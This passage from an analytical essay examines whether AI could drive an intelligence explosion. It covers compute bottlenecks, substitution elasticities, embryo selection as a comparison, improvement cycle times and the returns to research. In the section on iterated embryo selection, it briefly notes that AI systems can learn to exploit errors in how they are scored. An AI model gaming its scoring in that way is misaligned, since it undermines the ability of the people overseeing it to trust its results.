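Even buyers with enough money cannot always get chips on time. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI traces the shortage in late 2024 to advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and the shortage in 2025 to the memory itself. Power is another limit. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts by January 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). New data centres may have to wait for a connection to the grid, and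 their neighbours may object. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Training, experimental and inference compute

AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute produces the models they release. They use experimental compute for earlier work, such as running small trials, generating artificial training data and training models they never release. Inference compute runs finished models, both for customers and as AI agents that help with the companies' own research.

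Experiments cost far more than final training runs. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, but only 9.6% of that went to training the models it released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. These estimates have wide margins of error. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

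Serving customers also takes a large part of the total. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. Inference for research is growing fast, though probably from a very low level. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

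An AI system can work on saving all three kinds of compute. It can save training compute by improving training methods, which already reduce the compute needed to train a comparable model several-fold each year. It can save experimental compute by choosing better experiments. It can save inference compute by finding more efficient ways to run models, which lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Some of the difference may come from better software, and the rest from newer chips better suited to running agents.

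Obtaining more compute is harder. A company could move chips from serving customers to research. If it had split its compute evenly between the two, this would at most double its research compute, could be done only once, and would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. An AI could also earn money for its developer to spend on data centres, or help to design better chips, but both routes depend on factories and building work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better software can go into use almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction.

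### How a shortage of compute can limit research

Suppose that a company has plenty of AI researchers but no more chips. How much faster its research goes depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is compute and L is research labour, all starting at 1. ρ (rho) measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They are interchangeable when ρ is 1, and each depends more on the other as ρ falls.

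With K fixed at 1 and ρ at −1, ten times the labour multiplies the pace by 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. Adding more labour can never more than double the pace. With ρ at 0.5, ten times the labour multiplies the pace by 4.3, and there is no maximum.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
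| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

(At ρ = 0 the formula as written breaks down, but as ρ approaches 0 the pace approaches the square root of K × L.)

When ρ is −1, a laboratory that lacks compute gains little from extra researchers and needs more compute, much as a child who lacks iodine gains little from extra vitamins and needs more iodine.

Many economists report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead of ρ. Since σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), there is a maximum pace only if σ is below 1. One estimate of σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which gives a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research worked like manufacturing, unlimited AI labour would make it only about six times faster.

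The formula treats labour and compute as separate, but AIs that do research also run on chips. With a fixed number of chips, a company can get more AI labour only by running its models more efficiently, making them more capable, or taking chips from other uses.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

The economists Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ inside AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gathered 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, the average pay, the price of renting chips and the amount of research compute.

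Their method relies on the fact that compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily use compute in place of people, it should respond by buying far more compute per person. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the mix should hardly change. In symbols,

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(pay / price of compute) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. On this estimate, labour easily replaces compute, so a shortage of chips would not cap the pace of research.

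Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, because small ones can mislead. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the size of its largest training runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

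Both answers can come from the same history. Suppose, as a simplified example, that pay stays the same while the price of compute falls by 90%. Companies respond by using 100 times as much research compute per employee, and the largest training runs also become 100 times larger.

| | If compute is the input | If large experiments are the input |
|---|---|---|
| Change in price | one-tenth | 10 times |
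| Change in amount per employee | 100 times | none |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0 |

In the middle column, companies bought much more of something that had become cheap, as they would if it could replace people. In the right-hand column, each experiment became ten times more expensive, but companies still bought as many per employee, as they would if they could not do without experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute directly, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction does not affect their estimates of σ, but a change in it over time would. The assumption is a particular problem for the estimate of −0.10, because it holds the number of large experiments constant, so only the number of employees can respond to prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge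 that this estimate could be badly wrong.

The estimate of 2.58 has problems too. It fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, though 1 is within its margin of error. A value of 0.89 would imply a maximum pace of about 300 times the present one. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

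*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls their findings inconclusive and suggests better tests. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. More cheaply, it could ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

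Other work has not settled the question. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a case in which ρ is 0 and compute has two-thirds of the weight:

pace = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

Adding labour then always helps, but doubling it raises the pace of progress by only 26%. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, this cuts the estimated returns to research by about two thirds, to below 1, so doubling research labour would less than double software efficiency. Progress that relied on AI labour alone would then gradually slow down. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. On the limited data available, they think software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

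### Choosing better and smaller experiments

Better AI researchers might get around a shortage of chips by wasting fewer experiments, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues in detail. They could stop unpromising runs early, design each run to answer more questions, and predict how a large model will behave from much smaller ones. More efficient algorithms would also let a company run more experiments of the same quality on the same chips.

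Forethought also doubts that estimates from the rest of the economy apply. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labour thousands of times. They also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the economic estimates do leave out differences in workers' ability.

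Forethought's reply to the argument that AI progress requires large experiments is weaker. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so fewer experiments near the size of the largest models are possible now than a decade ago. Forethought argues that if such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain in efficiency came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. Bigger runs could therefore have kept measured progress steady even as new ideas became scarcer.

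The first direct measurements support the claim about better experiments, at least on a small scale. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half as much experimental compute. The paper also tested whether extra thought can replace experiments. In one version of the benchmark, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, had to keep working during each experiment until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment.

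This extra thinking reduced the experimental compute needed for the same result by about 28%, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include no saving, and it raised the total cost of a run by 53%. The exchange is still worth making when chips for large experiments are scarcer than money. However, every task in the benchmark ran on a single chip, and scoring a result typically took less than ten minutes.

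The hardest problem is knowing which small experiments to trust, because some designs may show their advantage only in large models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* considers this a crux of the debate. Researchers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. But predicting how a familiar design will perform at a larger size is easier than predicting which of two new designs will perform better at that size.

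### If compute stopped growing

Compute would keep growing even if spending on it stopped growing, because companies would still replace old chips with better ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

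Even without new chips, a company could train one much larger model by giving up everything else. If OpenAI had put its whole research budget for 2024 into final training runs, it would have had about ten times as much compute for them. By the scaling estimate above, that is worth about 15 points on the capabilities index. A company could do this only once, and it would have no research budget left for the experiments that show how to train the model well.

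In Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms come only from experimental compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the past trend implies. The model assumes that extra research labour has no effect, which rules out a software-only explosion, so these dates are a guide only if compute is the bottleneck.

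The constant-elasticity formula can show how much that assumption matters. Suppose algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, the stock of chips stops growing today, and AI systems do all the research labour. As algorithms improve, the same chips run proportionally more of these systems. Suppose also that improvements get harder to find at a rate that would keep progress linear if research effort stayed the same.

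| Assumption | Gain in efficiency after ten years |
|---|---|
| Extra AI labour has no effect | 12-fold |
| ρ = −1 | 20-fold |
| ρ = 0 | 42-fold |
| ρ = 0.5 | 120-fold |
| Compute keeps growing and the trend continues | 59,000-fold |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips could continue for years and still fall far behind the present trend. They depend heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research paid off somewhat better than the table assumes, progress in the ρ = 0.5 case would eventually speed up without limit. Forethought thinks research probably does pay off that well and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of compute would matter little at first and a great deal later. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training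 compute within a year.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they are of any use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 10 leaves capability at 100, because the better algorithms help only in training runs larger than the company has the compute for. An AI could then keep inventing better designs for years with no visible effect. Once new data centres opened, the unused designs would start to raise capability, and each doubling of T would quadruple it until T equalled A.

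## Genetic selection and the time one round of improvement takes

Choosing between embryos avoids several of the problems that have held back drugs and brain training, but each round takes a human generation. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, often have several embryos and can have each embryo's DNA tested before choosing one. Clinics have used such tests for decades to avoid serious inherited diseases, and some companies now offer predictions of intelligence too.

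### Why selection escapes most of the evolutionary objection

Evolution has had a long time to improve the brain, which is a reason to doubt that a simple change to a healthy one would make it much better. Embryo selection, however, doesn't alter the embryos. The parents could have conceived any of them naturally, and nearly every gene variant in them already occurs in healthy people. Healthy siblings often differ by 10 IQ points or more, so the effects of choosing the embryo with the higher predicted IQ are much less uncertain than those of redesigning a brain.

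Thousands of variants each affect intelligence slightly, and evolution is slow to act on such small effects, so selection also doesn't depend on finding one powerful variant that evolution missed. A polygenic score adds up the variants' estimated effects. To build one, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the average result.

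Selecting for higher IQ could still involve a trade-off with other traits. *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the Carmi Lab, which studies embryo screening, warns that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is correlated with higher risks of anorexia and autism. Parents could also select against those risks, but they would gain less on each trait because the embryo with the best score for one seldom has the best score for the others.

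### Number of embryos and accuracy of the score

The expected gain depends on how much the embryos differ, how many there are and how well the score predicts IQ:

gain in IQ points = 15 × 0.71 × accuracy × m

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The 0.71 is the square root of one half, included because siblings have about half as much genetic variance between them as unrelated people do. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and IQ, which equals the square root of the share of IQ variance that the score explains. The m is how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the embryos' average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

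| Embryos | m | Gain if the score explains 4.3% | Gain if it explains 14% | Gain if it explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

Selecting from more embryos soon brings diminishing returns. Choosing among 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the expected gain in intelligence, and a typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos. Better genetic scores help more, since a score that explains four times as much of the variance in intelligence doubles the gain.

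Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, concluded that selection might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, and larger effects over several generations. They estimated that choosing among ten embryos would gain 11.5 points on average. That figure matches the last column of the table, so it is a gain that might be possible with a far better score than today's.

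In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated what parents could gain with a real score. They had the DNA and cognitive test results of 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random into 500 imaginary couples, simulated the embryos each couple might have, and scored them. The score explained only 4.3% of the variance in IQ. Choosing the best of five embryos gained about 2.5 points, and the best of ten about 3, slightly less than the formula gives. The two papers differ mainly in the accuracy of the score, and hardly at all in the statistics.

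Any one family also can't count on getting the average gain. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, the score explains 15% of the variance and average parents choose among ten embryos. Their child's expected IQ is 106, but the likely range is about 88 to 125, and the child has a one-in-four chance of scoring below 100. The researchers also studied height in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

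### Evidence on today's scores

Polygenic scores usually predict less well between siblings than between strangers, because part of their success among strangers reflects differences in ancestry and family environment, and siblings share both. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues from a large study of siblings that even a perfect score based on common variants could explain only 14% of the variance in IQ. Selecting among ten embryos with such a score would gain about 6 points, less than the 8 points by which one person's result typically changes between two tests a month apart.

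That comparison understates how useful the gain is, because a genetic advantage may last, unlike the effect of a lucky day on a test. The 14% limit may also be too low, since results on short tests contain a lot of chance error. Suppose that only 60% of the variance in test results reflects lasting differences between people. A genetic score that explains 14% of the variance in results then explains 23% of the variance in lasting ability (0.14 / 0.6), and the gain from ten embryos rises to about 8 points. Including rare variants, which most genetic scores leave out, could increase the gain further.

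*A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, advises against using polygenic screening on its own as a routine way to choose embryos, partly because nobody has established its long-term effects on children's health. Selection for intelligence likewise lacks direct evidence from children. Polygenic scores also predict less well for people without European ancestry, and older women usually have fewer embryos to choose from.

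### What companies claim

In 2025, *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reported that selecting embryos with a predictor from the company Herasight would add 6 to 9 IQ points, depending on the number of embryos. Herasight's competitor Nucleus Genomics projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain over an average embryo is half that, or about 7 points.

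By the formula above, both claims imply a score that explains about a fifth of the variance in IQ, more than four times as much as the 2019 score did. One company's researchers have reported roughly this accuracy among siblings, after correcting for errors in the tests. But the company has kept its method secret, so outsiders can't check the score.

A genetic score can have some predictive value without any single marker being decisive. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* (2025) correctly objects that intelligence has no definitive set of genetic markers, but a better reason for caution is that parents would be paying for a result nobody can confirm for many years. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that scientists are divided and that professional organisations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless.

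Even if the claims are right, the effect on a whole country would be small at first. If 3% of children came from selected embryos and each gained 7 IQ points, the national average would rise by 0.2 points, compared with about 3 points a decade from the Flynn effect.

### Why editing many genes is not yet practical

Gene editing could in principle achieve more than selection, because it isn't limited to the variants that two parents carry. In June 2026, Moran's *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* described a recent advance. Base editing changes DNA without cutting both strands, so it avoids the chromosome damage that conventional CRISPR editing can cause. The Columbia team edited three genes, according to Gubailovsky in the Russian magazine TechInsider.

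Three edits could prevent a disease caused by a single faulty gene, but they would do little for intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that each edit adds 0.1 IQ points and has a 98% chance of working without an unwanted change. A gain of 10 points would take 100 edits, and all 100 would succeed in only about 13% of embryos (0.98^100).

Editors also need to know which variants to change. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant linked to higher scores may do nothing itself and just sit near the one that matters. Selection still works in that case, because the embryo usually inherits both. Editing only the variant that does nothing would not raise scores. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly told SynBioBeta, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". These obstacles are real, although Anomaly's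 company sells selection, which competes with editing.

### How long one round takes

Cycle time is the time from starting one round of improvement to being able to use its result in the next. For embryo selection, it is one human generation, because the selected children have to grow up before they can have children.

Iterated embryo selection would shorten each round. Scientists would take stem cells from the embryos with the best genetic scores, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again, all in a laboratory. Several generations might then fit into a few years. The method depends on making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which is still experimental. Scientists could also select for ten generations before any child was old enough to take an IQ test, so an error in the score would build up unnoticed, much as AI systems can learn to exploit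 errors in how they are scored.

The table compares rough cycle times. The AI times follow examples in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026).

| Improvement | Time for one round | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 25 to 30 years | Children have to grow up |
| School reform | 10 to 20 years | Pupils have to pass through the new system |
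| New drug | About 10 years | Researchers test safety and benefits in stages |
| New chip-making technology | Decades | Engineers have to invent and build the machinery |
| Better initial training for an AI model | Months | The training run itself takes a long time |
| Change to the code around a model | Seconds or longer | The new version has to run before anyone can score it |

A single experiment, such as the knapsack trial, can take much less time than a full round of improvement, which includes finding and approving a new drug. The fastest AI loop, in which an agent rewrites the code around itself, is also the least powerful. Ord expects its gains to run out quickly if the underlying model never changes.

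### An invented example of compounding

Suppose each round of improvement raises some ability by 5% of its current level. The 5% figure is invented to show the effect of cycle time.

| Cycle time | Rounds in 30 years | Gain per round | Final ability, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 3 months | 120 | 5% | About 350 |
| 3 months | 120 | 5% at first, then each gain 3% smaller than the last | About 5 |

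The first two rows use the same method with the same gain per round, so they differ only because the second repeats it 120 times (1.05^120 ≈ 350). In the third row, the gain shrinks each round, from 5% to 4.85% to 4.70% and so on, down to 0.13% in the last. Ability would stay below 5.2 times its starting level however many rounds were run, and faster cycles would only bring it near that limit sooner.

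Short cycles therefore don't guarantee an explosion, but they still matter. Even in the third row, ability rises by about 20% in the first year, while one 30-year cycle raises it by 5%. The returns to research determine which of the two AI rows is closer to reality.

### Consent, approval and safety testing

Some of the delay in human enhancement is deliberate. Adults must consent to take part in a drug trial, and an ethics committee must approve it. An embryo cannot consent, so its parents decide for it, and a mistake could affect a person for life and be passed on to their children. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which between 13% and 28% of respondents supported testing embryos for intelligence. The page adds that support for IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby in 1978 and then rose sharply, so public opinion may not delay embryo selection for long.

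AI developers can test most changes on a copy of a model without asking anyone's permission. They still need time for safety testing, and governments may require more of it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

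A mandatory delay before release need not lengthen the research cycle, because a company waiting for permission to release a model could still use it internally to help build the next one. The delay would lengthen the cycle only if the rule also covered internal use, or if the company needed revenue from the release to pay for more research. A limit on capability growth would restrict self-improvement directly, but regulators would need a reliable measure of capability to enforce it.

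A modest delay in every round could greatly reduce the total gain. In the invented example, one extra month of testing would lengthen the cycle from three months to four. Only 90 rounds would then fit into 30 years, and a 5% gain per round would multiply ability by 81 instead of 350. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their cycle times, which would show whether they were getting shorter.

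### When feedback is slow or the system is opaque

Max Daniel, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, responded to a commenter who had argued that developers could adjust an AI's settings even if nobody understood its thinking, and that this would be easier than improving humans unless an AI took 20 years to train. Daniel agreed that AI would probably have shorter feedback loops than education reform or genetic engineering. But he said it could lose this advantage, because its thinking might be even harder to understand than a person's and progress on some tasks might depend on slow feedback from the real world.

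The opacity of AI models has not been a serious obstacle so far, because training improves them without anyone understanding their weights. It could become one if developers had to understand a model before trusting it to design the next one.

Slow feedback is the more serious problem, because testing a robot or a new drug takes as long as the robot needs to move through the real world or the drug needs to act on a body. Simulations help only if what an AI learns in them also works in the real world. Even within AI research, cycles may lengthen as the tasks get harder. If developers want to train an agent for projects that take it a month, they may have to wait a month to score each attempt. They can run thousands of attempts at once, but each one would still take a month.

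Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also applies within a cycle. If AI instantly did the two weeks of programming in a 13-week cycle, training and testing would still take 11 weeks.

### Why growth cannot easily reach infinity

Some mathematical models of AI progress predict infinite capability by a definite date. A common version is

rate of improvement = k × A^p

Here A is capability, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. They expect the model to fail before then, perhaps after a period of very fast growth.

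The formula treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped to produce the next one. In practice, a better AI has to finish a round of work before its successor can start. Ord therefore adds the gains one round at a time:

capability after the next round = A + f(A)

The function f(A) is the gain that a system with capability A produces in one round. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, capability rises to 2 after one round, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If capability grew continuously under the same rule, it would reach infinity in the time the first round takes. With separate rounds, capability is still finite at any given date if rounds have a minimum length, because each round adds a finite amount and only a finite number of rounds can happen by then.

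To reach infinity by a certain date, a system would have to complete infinitely many rounds before it. That is possible only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for their total length to stay finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. Each doubling of chip speed halves the time needed for the next doubling. If the first takes two years, the total is

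2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many rounds can take forever even if their length approaches zero. If the rounds take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, the first million take only about 14 years, but the total grows without limit as rounds are added.

Ord proves that a singularity requires the rounds of improvement to take a finite total time and their gains to add up without limit. Adding just 1 to capability each round is enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough, but even enormous gains don't produce a singularity if they shorten too slowly. Real rounds probably have a minimum length, because training, testing and manufacturing all take some time.

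This leaves many forms of growth that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity. If capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times higher after a year but still finite at every later date. In the example with f(A) = A², each round roughly squares capability, so the number of digits about doubles. Continuous models also allow such growth, but only for a narrow range of formulas, such as a rate of improvement equal to A × ln(A). With a minimum round length, it is the normal result whenever f(A) grows more than proportionally with A.

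Ord thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would have several phases. Progress would start exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work and improvement cycles got shorter, growth would become faster than exponential. Once the cycles could shrink no further, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then level off as the remaining improvements ran out.

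The result makes the most extreme forecasts less believable. In Bostrom's hyperbolic model, for example, the gain goes from thousandfold to infinite in about three days, so AI systems would have to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement in that time.

A measure of capability can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system stopped making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, its average time between failures would become infinite, even if it could do nothing outside that set. Ord gives a similar warning about METR's time horizon. Researchers also cannot tell from a few years of accelerating progress whether a singularity will follow, because that depends on how the gains and cycle times behave later.

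Progress could be too fast to manage even if capability never became infinite. If every round took three months, the example with f(A) = A² would still multiply capability by more than three million in 15 months. Ord makes the same point with a much milder case. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of its growth, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

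## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Even with short cycles, an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to speed up the search for the next one by more than the search slows down as the easy ideas run out. Human enhancement never came close to meeting this condition, and researchers disagree about whether AI will meet it.

### Why human enhancement did not feed on itself

A new drug can speed up the search for the next one only if the researchers take it and work better as a result. The gains in healthy adults were too small for that, and they came on tasks such as remembering lists, which make up little of a researcher's job.

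Suppose, generously, that a drug made researchers 2% more productive, that one in ten enhancement researchers took it, and that the field would otherwise need 20 years to find another drug as good. The field would work 0.2% faster and find the next drug about two weeks early. Even this assumes that the second drug's effect would add to the first's, which is doubtful if both affect the brain in much the same way.

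Iodine and schooling reached many people, some of whom became scientists. But few of those scientists work on raising intelligence, and higher test scores did not make further doses of iodine more useful. Embryo selection could in principle lead to better embryo selection, since a selected child might grow up to improve the genetic scores used to choose embryos. That child would start work more than 20 years after the selection.

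Improvements in culture and tools did compound, although they didn't change the design of the brain. A notation or a measuring instrument helps everyone who uses it, including the people who invent the next one. It also remains useful after its inventor dies, while a drug wears off and a practised skill is lost when its owner dies. AI software is like a tool in this respect, because a company can give an improved model to all its researchers at once.

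Evolution offers another kind of evidence. Over several million years, natural selection made the brains of our ape ancestors about three times as large, and humans eventually became able to build rockets. Yudkowsky argues that the later steps did not take far longer than the earlier ones, as they should have if better brains had brought rapidly diminishing returns. This happened without feedback, since smarter apes did not make natural selection better at improving brains. A system that could improve the process that designs it might progress much faster.

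This is good evidence that the brains of our ancestors were nowhere near a limit. It is weaker evidence about how much difference a given improvement in a brain makes. People with much the same brains as ours lived as hunter-gatherers for most of our species' history, so the rockets are due in large part to accumulated culture. Competition between increasingly clever apes may also have strengthened the selection for intelligence, which could have masked diminishing returns.

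### The feedback model

Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation to describe the equivalent loop in AI:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, L is research labour and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because some of them duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress half as fast once efficiency has quadrupled.

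When people do the research, L does not depend on A, so growth slows unless companies keep hiring. When AI does all the research, L rises with A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. This means that doubling the total research effort must more than double the software's efficiency.

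Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| r | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | 20th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 45 months |

The cases diverge slowly, so the difference would be easy to miss in noisy data. Three doublings take 34 months if r is 1.2 and 39 months if it is 0.8. Taken literally, an r of 1.2 leads to infinite efficiency after about 15 years, which Ord's minimum cycle time rules out.

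Chan and colleagues get a much faster acceleration. They average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and so an r of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. This time depends on β as well as r. With the same r and a β of 0.5, it would be about 32 months.

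### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research labour. This works because, if software improves at a steady rate, L^λ × A^(−β) must be constant, so efficiency doubles λ/β times each time labour doubles. Tadepalli compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
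|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run a model | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the first range excludes values below 1. I put little weight on that exception, because the ranges don't account for several problems that Chan and colleagues describe.

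Most of these estimates measure the compute needed to train a model. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends instead on the compute needed to use one, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar. The data also come from years when compute grew rapidly. If some methods help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, then r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. A shortage of compute for experiments would lower it further.

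Other errors could push the estimates the opposite way. Most estimates ignore post-training, and better AI researchers may be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people named on published papers, which could bias r in either direction. The model itself has a track record only in industries that grew by a few percent a year.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

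The condition on r describes a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a test that researchers can apply now, while people still do much of it. The loop sustains an acceleration, with no growth in compute or staff, if

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

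Points here are on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first factor is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is 6.5, as in the scaling formula for training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. For each improvement to speed up the next, the second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive.

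The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Passing the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

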